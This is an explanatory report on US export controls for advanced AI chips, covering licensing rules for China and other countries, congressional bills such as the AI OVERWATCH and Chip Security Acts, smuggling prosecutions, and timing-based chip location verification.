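A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 GB, which fits on either the H20 or the H100. The H20 reads memory at 4,000 GB a second, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second for a single user. The H100 reads at 3,350 GB a second, which limits it to 48. Each token also requires about 140 billion operations, which the H20 could do 2,100 times a second. Its processor therefore spends most of its time waiting for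 the memory, and a faster processor would not increase the number of tokens per second.

The comparison changes when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everybody's next token. On these figures, the H20's processor becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100's at about 295, so the H100 can produce far more text in total. Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20, because the chip must also read a separate record of each one. In training, the chip works on very large batches, and processing power usually matters most. Nearly seven H20s would be needed to match the peak processing speed of one H100.

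A limit on TPP therefore restricted training models more than running them. This gap mattered more by 2025, because run-time compute had become more important. In April 2025, the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or connection speed. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the change, and took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

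### The AI Diffusion Rule

While BIS was closing gaps in the controls on China, the Biden administration was preparing a much broader system. BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, or to export the parameters of the most advanced AI models unless their developers had published them.

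Officials gave two reasons for covering friendly countries. First, Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips in places without controls, and BIS thought there was some risk of theft or diversion (moving a chip to a buyer or country for which it was not licensed) even in a close ally. Second, BIS wanted the largest training clusters to stay in countries it considered low-risk. But it accepted that foreign companies needed large numbers of chips for the rest of the world to benefit from AI, so the rule had exceptions of different sizes.

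The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, could get chips almost freely. Buyers in China and the other arms-embargoed countries could expect to be refused. Most countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel, were in the middle tier, and each had a cumulative cap of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

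Companies could get more chips if BIS validated that their data centres met its standards for security and reporting. A company from the United States or an allied country could apply once for approval to build in most of the world. It then had to keep at least 75% of its computing power in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for approval in one country at a time, with a limit that was to rise to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

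Under an exception for small orders, a buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips didn't count towards the national cap. This would have covered nearly every university and start-up that wanted its own chips. Those that rented chips would have depended on how much capacity cloud providers could build locally. The percentage limits favoured hyperscalers with huge fleets in the United States, because 7% of a larger fleet allowed them more chips.

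Nvidia attacked the rule as overreach, and governments in the middle tier objected to their ranking. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that the rule would hold back American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. In the meantime, the 2023 rules stayed in force, so Poland and Brazil could keep buying chips without an American licence, while the Gulf states still needed one.

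### Licences by negotiation

President Trump visited the Gulf in the same week that his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. The United States and the UAE agreed on plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. The two governments also discussed letting the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth for the Emirati company G42 and most of the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to invest in data centres in the United States. The Diffusion Rule's cap would have allowed the UAE about 50,000 H100s over three years, apart from chips for validated data centres.

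These deals did not change the law, so companies still had to apply to BIS for each licence, and the first large licences took months. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

Negotiation lets the US government tailor the terms to each buyer and ask for something in return. It also makes the outcome hard to predict, because no published table shows how many chips each country can have. It favors buyers with something to offer, such as a Gulf state that can promise billions of dollars of investment, over those with little to bargain with, such as a start-up in a country that has no such deal.

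The administration also bargained with the chip makers. In July 2025 it reversed its decision on the H20, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from H20s and comparable AMD chips sold in China. In December, Trump announced that he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, and that the government's share would be 25%.

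The legal basis for these payments is doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging fees for licence applications. For the H200, the government collects its 25% as an import tariff, which is possible because the chips have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The tariff applies to the chips' value on entry, so an H200 valued at $30,000 would incur $7,500. Khawam (2026) notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that critics also question whether the tariff is legal, and that earlier administrations had refused to negotiate over controls meant to protect national security.

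### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

BIS turned the H200 decision into a regulation on 15 January 2026. Until then, it had reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, which means that it normally refused them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips that fall below two ceilings:

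- a TPP of less than 21,000
- memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 GB a second

The H200 is well within both ceilings. BIS's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a TPP of about 20,900 and only just qualifies. Blackwell chips exceed both ceilings. Unlike the 2022 and 2023 limits, the rule limits memory bandwidth directly, so a chip maker can't compensate for a lower TPP with very fast memory.

An applicant must meet a long list of conditions to qualify for case-by-case review, which doesn't guarantee a licence. Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The seller must show that exports to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau also may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to American customers since the product's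 launch. This limit applies to each product separately, so the total volume allowed depends on how many products qualify. Khawam estimates that total at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

An independent laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial interest in the sale. It can test a sample from each batch. The test doesn't show officials what the buyer will do with the chips.

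Other conditions deal with the buyer. End-use controls, which depend on what an item is for, bar the chips from going to military or intelligence users or towards nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programmes. The buyer must have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to identify its own customers, and must keep prohibited users from reaching the chips over a network. The seller must give BIS a list of any remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise not to pass on models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

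These promises are hard to check. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who warned that buyers could redirect the chips once they were in China. The most likely buyers also have documented links to the Chinese armed forces. One of them, Tencent, is on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that a policy of selling AI chips to China could not be both permissive and enforceable, and that the United States should sell none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions and told Congress that Nvidia would have to accept them.

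BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year. Sales have been small, partly because the Chinese government told companies to hold back orders. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December 2026.

### Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad

The January rule relaxed the policy only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. A Chinese company's application for H200s for a data centre in Shanghai would therefore be considered on its merits, while its subsidiary in Malaysia can expect a refusal for the same chips.

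BIS issued guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies in June 2026. The licence requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a sale to an address in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur may still need a licence. The seller has to find out who owns the customer, which is easy for a well-known company and much harder for a new one with several layers of shareholders. The requirement does not by itself cover a Chinese company that only rents chips.

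### The AI OVERWATCH Act

BIS can tighten or relax its rules without a vote in Congress, and by late 2025 many members of both parties wanted more control over the agency. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, days after Trump's announcement about the H200. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) compared the bill to Congress's oversight of arms sales.

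In its original form, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) required BIS to send Congress any licence to export advanced chips to countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would have to name the buyer and certify that there were enforceable ways to keep the chips from supporting that country's military or intelligence services, and that American buyers would not face a shortage. Congress could then block the sale by passing a joint resolution.

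Blocking a sale this way is difficult because the president can veto the resolution, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales under a similar law from 1976, according to Khawam, and none has stopped a sale. The 1976 law has had more effect through disclosure and informal pressure. The State Department usually tells the relevant committees about a planned arms sale in advance, and generally waits if a senior member objects.

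The House Foreign Affairs Committee strengthened the bill before approving it by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Under the new version, Congress would review sales of chips such as the H200, and BIS would have to refuse every licence for anything more powerful. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a Senate version in April with Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, among its co-sponsors.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) set the threshold for automatic refusal at a TPP of 21,000, the same as BIS's January ceiling, or a density of 21 for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. It set a much lower threshold for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, starting at a TPP of 4,800, or less for dense chips, to stop companies from designing new products just under the limits. But a new chip with the H20's exact figures would still avoid automatic refusal, because its TPP is under 2,400 and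 its density under 3.2. It would need only the 30-day notice to Congress, which the bill also requires for any data-centre chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB a second or more.

The April bill would also have cancelled existing licences for these chips and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. It would have eased some exports by letting American cloud providers apply for trusted status, which would allow them to send chips to their own data centres in most of the world without a licence. Trusted providers would have to keep most of their computing power in the United States, screen their customers and undergo a yearly audit or attestation. Foreign cloud providers could not apply, though BIS would have to consider extending the scheme to allies. In countries where imports need a licence, this would give American hyperscalers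 an advantage over local competitors. Smaller American providers would probably find the fixed costs of security and auditing harder to bear.

The GAIN AI Act would have made chip makers serve American customers before exporting to China. It passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill after the administration and Nvidia lobbied against it. David Sacks, then the White House official in charge of AI policy, also criticised a similar bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, and agreed with a social media post that described it as an attack on the president's authority.

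Its supporters tried the same route again in 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to one has a good chance of becoming law. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Banks had added the Act to the Senate's version. In September, Senate Democrats pressed Trump over chip exports as he met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The last approval the Act needed had to come from Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that he had backed it for the first time.

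The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. A day later, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the text included the AI OVERWATCH Act and that Congress was on course to pass the bill within days. The agreed version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, but the April bill set no end date. Faisal reports that it would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and would deal with Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres.

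### Security against sales

Supporters of the controls argue that China's AI developers lack computing power more than anything else. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that the shortage of advanced chips was the main thing preventing China from overtaking the United States. A leading AI scientist at Alibaba made a similar point at a conference in Beijing that month, putting the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at no more than 20%, mainly because of a lack of computing power. Company researchers have an interest in asking for more chips, but it would be odd to exaggerate the shortage to a Chinese audience.

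On this view, every chip sold to China reduces an American lead. American Compass, a conservative think tank, called that lead enormous when it endorsed Mast's bill (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*). Some AI developers agree, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared selling the chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use the chips, while Nvidia earns money by selling to both.

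Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls have failed. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and that the controls had given Chinese companies the motive and government support to develop their own chips faster. Sacks made a similar case for the administration, arguing that if Chinese developers use American chips, the United States keeps some influence over them and the revenue goes to Nvidia instead of Huawei. Chipmakers also benefit when developers write software for their chips, because it is then harder for those developers to switch.

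Nvidia's accounts only partly support the claim about lost markets. Its sales to China, including Hong Kong, nearly tripled under the controls, from $5.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $10.3 billion the next year and $17.1 billion the year after. This was mainly because Nvidia kept finding chips it was allowed to sell. But sales elsewhere grew much faster, so China's share of revenue fell from 21% to 13%.

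Nvidia's sales in China fell steeply after April 2025. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, its revenue from less advanced chips there was $2.4 billion, about 2% of its total, according to Faisal. Total revenue still doubled over the year to $115.8 billion, and Nvidia attributed $107.6 billion of that to data centres. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no revenue from data-centre computing products in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

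Nvidia has kept growing despite losing most of its Chinese market, because demand exceeds supply and other customers buy the chips instead. While supply is short, more exports to China could mean longer waits elsewhere. On paper, the January rule protects American customers from such delays. Smaller developers in Europe, India or Africa have no such protection and would compete with Chinese companies for the same chips.

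The argument about faster rivals is harder to settle. Chinese chip makers' large share of their home market fits Huang's account. But the Chinese government was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022, and it discouraged companies from buying H20s and H200s when Washington was willing to allow their sale. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media in January 2026 that imports would not weaken the country's determination to develop its own chips. If he is right, selling to China gives Nvidia revenue and Chinese developers more computing power, but does little to slow Huawei. The Senate's April bill would have required the administration to report on whether China would scale back its own chip production if it could buy American chips.

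Sales figures also miss the chips that reach China illegally. Huang acknowledged to the Senate in December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country.

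## Diverted chips and the proposal to verify where chips are

Huang changed his position in his statement to the Senate. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. Since then, prosecutors in the United States and Singapore have brought a series of criminal cases, and Congress has taken up a bill that would require a way to check where exported chips end up.

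### The criminal cases

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters reported that prosecutors accused them of helping to smuggle at least $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. The alleged scheme involved false documents and dummy servers staged to mislead inspectors, according to *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the official announcement as copied by MCAC, a Maryland police information centre. The US attorney for Manhattan said in the U.S. Department of Justice release that the aim was to drive sales. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it cooperated with investigators.

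Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors still have to prove their case against Liaw and Chang.

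The $2.5 billion figure is the value of the servers that one company in Southeast Asia bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. The indictment singles out about $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. At an illustrative price of $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 10,000 chips, and $2.5 billion about 50,000.

A June 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee questioning Nvidia's compliance with the export rules used the smaller figure. It also listed a case involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips that defendants had exported or tried to export, and another involving millions of dollars of GPUs sent to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In the second case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that four people ran the operation from September 2023 to November 2025.

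Singapore has brought its own cases under its fraud laws, not American export controls. After an anonymous tip, the authorities investigated servers that might contain Nvidia chips and that had gone to Malaysia and possibly beyond. They charged three men in February 2025. Hsiao (2026), in *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, reported further charges against four people and four companies in July 2026. In November, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe over 917 servers, bringing the total to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

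Two companies linked to Shi had purportedly acquired these servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud by Aperia. If each server held eight chips, they held about 7,300 in all. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* called the servers smuggled, but the charges concern false statements and criminal proceeds. A conviction would not necessarily show where the servers are now.

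### Estimates of how many chips get through

Court cases give only a minimum for the number of diverted chips, because they cover only the shipments that investigators found. Estimates of the total depend on much weaker evidence.

In July 2025, the *Financial Times* concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened its controls that spring. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people involved in the trade. At $50,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that would be about 20,000 chips. Reporters can use such evidence to establish that a trade exists and roughly how large the visible part is, but they see only the contracts that people choose to show them.

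*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a Center for a New American Security report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates the total number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide because the estimate relies largely on press reports and accounts from the trade, which can exaggerate, overlap or miss whole operations.

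Epoch AI's figures imply that Chinese companies held about 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. If the median estimate is right and the smuggled chips were about as fast as an H100, one year of smuggling added roughly a sixth to that total. This would matter a great deal to a few Chinese developers, even if it did little to change the balance between the United States and China.

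### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, became a large buyer of Nvidia's chips within a few years. In October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick in response to a press investigation that had traced billions of dollars of chips to the company (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). He described Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, which he called a Chinese government-owned cloud company. He called the case one of diversion, but nobody has yet proved that in court.

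The American inquiry started well before the letter. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) summarises a November 2026 statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments on the inquiry's history. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 after identifying possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents checked the company in person in Singapore with local law enforcement officials. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) also reports the check. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

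On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its public list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, as reported in Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026). The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). They now need a licence for every item covered by American export rules, including ordinary computer parts, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security will normally refuse to grant one. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, a lower standard than finding that diversion took place.

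Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing. During that time, other American suppliers had no public notice that Megaspeed was under investigation. Authorities often keep an investigation secret to avoid alerting its target, but a supplier screening customers against public lists would have found nothing about Megaspeed.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in November that it had also investigated Alice Huang, formerly Megaspeed's managing director and one of the people who controlled it, but not for espionage. Neither she nor Megaspeed was among the five people and six companies facing charges in mid-November. Tom's Hardware reports that Megaspeed has announced an audit of its restricted chips.

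That month, reports emerged of a relationship between Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, who then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. The reports raised a question about how Nvidia screened this customer, because compliance staff must be able to turn away a buyer who is close to their boss. Democrats on two House committees asked Lutnick whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators, and whether anyone had halted the inquiry or moved it to the Justice Department. The two departments' statement did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

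### What sellers have to know about their buyers

American export rules require sellers to know their customers, though less thoroughly than banks must. According to a U.S. Department of Justice court filing, the licence requirement depends on where a chip is going, who will use it and for what, so sellers have to find out all three. For AI chips, they also have to identify the buyer's ultimate parent company.

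Sellers cannot protect themselves by not asking questions, because the export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate failure to look. BIS tells sellers to watch for warning signs and resolve them before shipping. Examples include a customer that is reluctant to say who will use the chips, one that entered the business only after the October 2022 controls, or one whose data centre lacks the power or cooling to run what it has ordered.

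Megaspeed shows why ownership is hard to judge. If a company headquartered in China controlled it, Nvidia needed a licence to sell it advanced chips, even for delivery to Singapore. If it was an independent Singaporean company, many of the same sales needed no licence. The Entity List notice gives "7Road International", a former parent's name, as another name for both the Singaporean and the Thai Megaspeed companies. That is good reason for a seller to ask more questions, but it doesn't establish who controls the company now.

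The government has not always made the rule clear. At the end of May 2026, the Commerce Department acted to close a possible loophole it had created a year earlier, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). During that year, companies may have sent chips as advanced as Blackwell to Chinese firms outside China, believing they needed no licence.

Resale weakens the check further. Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers and distributors, who sell complete machines to cloud companies or other resellers. For example, a chip maker might sell to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a cloud company that secretly passes the machines on. The chip maker knows the server maker well. The server maker knows the distributor and has a signed statement about the final customer. Only the distributor has met the cloud company.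 One false statement at the end of the chain is enough to mislead every company before it, even if the companies at the start all did their checks honestly.

Invoices are also a poor guide to where chips are. In February 2025, a Singaporean minister told parliament that the Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore accounted for less than 1% of the company's revenue. Nvidia billed companies there for much more, but shipped the rest to other countries. This is usually legitimate, because large companies often buy through a regional office. But it means a sale recorded in Singapore could involve chips in almost any country.

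Sellers also have little reason to keep checking on chips after delivery, when they have already been paid, so following up falls mainly to BIS. CyberScoop quotes a critic, Withers, who says the agency is chronically short of resources and that one shipment of high-end chips cost more than its annual enforcement budget. In November 2026, BIS addressed part of the problem by extending its licence requirement to five more countries because of the risk of diversion.

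Strict screening is harder on smaller developers than on hyperscalers. A two-year-old start-up that has a plain website, buys through a reseller and keeps its servers in another company's data center looks a lot like a shell company. It may have to produce more documents and wait longer than Microsoft would, or the seller may decide that a small order isn't worth the risk.

### Measuring distance by timing a reply

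Location verification would let a seller or a government check where a chip is after the sale, even if it had been resold. The best-known method estimates how far away the chip is from the time a message takes to travel there and back. Satellite positioning, the usual way to locate a phone, works badly inside a data centre, and the operator could feed the receiver a false signal.

The timing method relies on a secret number, called a private key, stored inside the chip. The chip can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs already contain such keys, which customers use to check that a chip is genuine. A location check would work as follows:

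1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the clock and confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number prevents the chip's owner from preparing a reply in advance. The last step depends on the speed of light. In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km in a millisecond, and the message has to travel in both directions:

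greatest distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time in ms ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. If the chip spends 2 of those milliseconds producing its signature, it must be within 800 km. But a cautious checker wouldn't subtract the signing time, because an owner who found a way to sign faster could then keep the chip farther away than the calculation suggested. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the distance the checker must allow for, so chips that sign quickly make the test more precise.

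The table applies the formula to a trusted server in Singapore.

| Location of the chip | Approximate distance from Singapore | Shortest possible round trip in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 310 km | 3 ms |
| Jakarta, Indonesia | 900 km | 9 ms |
| Bangkok, Thailand | 1,430 km | 14 ms |
| Sanya, in the far south of China | 1,980 km | 20 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

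A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen or Sanya, even if its owner has a faster connection than ordinary fibre. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip must be within 1,500 km.

An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it is far away, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. A chip operating lawfully in Jakarta might well fail a 10-millisecond test from Singapore, and one in Bangkok always would. The checker would need servers near most of the places where customers keep their chips, and would have to make allowances for honest customers with poor connections.

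The test is less useful close to China. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a reply would have to reach a server there in under 2 milliseconds to show that a chip was not in China. Ordinary network delays could easily use up that time. Several servers can narrow down the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them, but each still gives only a maximum distance.

A chip that is switched off or disconnected does not reply. It may be in a warehouse, in a secure facility that keeps its computers off the internet, or in China. The method only helps enforcement if owners have to answer regularly and somebody investigates when they don't. The test also locates the private key, and it locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. Anyone who managed to extract the key could leave a small device near the server to answer in the chip's place.

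The method also does not identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips would pass every test. Megaspeed was a cloud company, so officials would need its customer records as well as the location of its chips to know who benefited from the chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with Cotton sponsoring it in the Senate. The original bill would have required exported AI chips to have a mechanism to verify their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version in March 2026. It would require only a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

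The March version allows several kinds of mechanism. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists data centre inspections, company attestations and location signals, or pings, which a chip sends when it comes online. The Commerce Department decides which to require, and Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one is enough. The department could therefore carry out the law without requiring any chip to report its location.

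This choice would greatly affect how well the Act works. An attestation is a company's own statement that its chips are where they should be, and a buyer who has already lied to get the chips can lie again. Audits are better, but the bill describes them as "periodic". Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be unannounced or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, so that the operator cannot rearrange the site beforehand. As the allegations in the Super Micro case suggest, false documents could defeat an attestation, and dummy servers could deceive an inspector who only counted machines. But a dummy server could not sign a message with the key of a chip that was in China. An inspector could also run that test on site, combining the two methods.

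The deadlines changed too. Rehman compared the March 2026 text with the original:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after the Act becomes law | One year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering to BIS | 180 days | One year |
| Government assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| Requirement to use stronger mechanisms | Commerce must impose it if appropriate | Commerce may impose it, within two years of the assessment |

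If the Act becomes law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic requirement could start as late as December 2027, and stronger mechanisms as late as the end of 2030. Rehman assumes that industry pressure explains the delays. The department could move faster, but several generations of chips could go on sale before 2030, and these deadlines would let exporters ship them with only the basic mechanism.

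The reporting rule would require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering. Companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism, because otherwise every broken network cable could lead to a report. The bill also lets the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman would make this record compulsory. The record resembles the international chip register that Sastry and colleagues proposed, but it would cover only exports from one country's suppliers.

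The basic requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip already installed in a Malaysian data centre would not need a new mechanism while it stayed with the same owner. The Act would therefore do little at first about the many chips already abroad.

Lawmakers have attached the Chip Security Act to the same defence bill as the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chip-making equipment. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to a final vote in both chambers, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security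 and Match Acts* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that members of both parties support the export measures. As of 9 December, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and the deadlines above come from the committee's version, which the negotiators were free to change.

### Feasibility, security and lost sales

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when he discussed the technical details with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this".

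Foster's account is evidence against the claim that the measures are infeasible, but he wants the bill to pass, Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when asked to confirm what he said. His account also does not show how well the measures would work against a determined smuggler.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. It can also indicate which country a chip is in, partly from how long messages take to reach Nvidia's servers. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

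Fleet Intelligence, a commercial product, therefore already contains the main parts of a location check, but customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler can decline. Unlike a tool for honest customers, an enforcement tool has to work even when the owner is trying to defeat it. It also has to cover hundreds of thousands of chips without producing so many false alarms that officials stop paying attention. The association is right that nobody has tested such a system on that scale. Its objection is weaker now than it was against the original bill, because the Commerce Department can start with audits, which are an old technique.

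Another objection is that new security features might create new weaknesses. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips would help hackers and hostile governments. A backdoor gives an outsider hidden access to a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it. A location check needs neither, because the chip only has to sign a random number, and the server doesn't need to read the owner's data or be able to disable the chip.

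Even so, a flaw in the software that answers the checks could give an attacker a way in. Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping the software small and open to inspection. A database of the world's AI chips would also interest spies and thieves. Collecting only a yes or no for each chip, instead of its exact position, would reduce that risk.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. This could make a smuggled chip useless, which location checks alone cannot do. It would also let whoever issued the licences shut down a customer's computers. Reber's warning applies much more to this proposal than to the Chip Security Act.

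The industry also fears losing sales if foreign customers prefer chips that don't report their location. The concern is reasonable where buyers distrust the American government, and Chinese officials have already claimed that Nvidia's chips contain tracking features. But the Act would apply to all American suppliers of advanced chips, so a customer could not avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD. The main alternative would be a Chinese chip, and Chinese makers do not yet produce enough for their own market.

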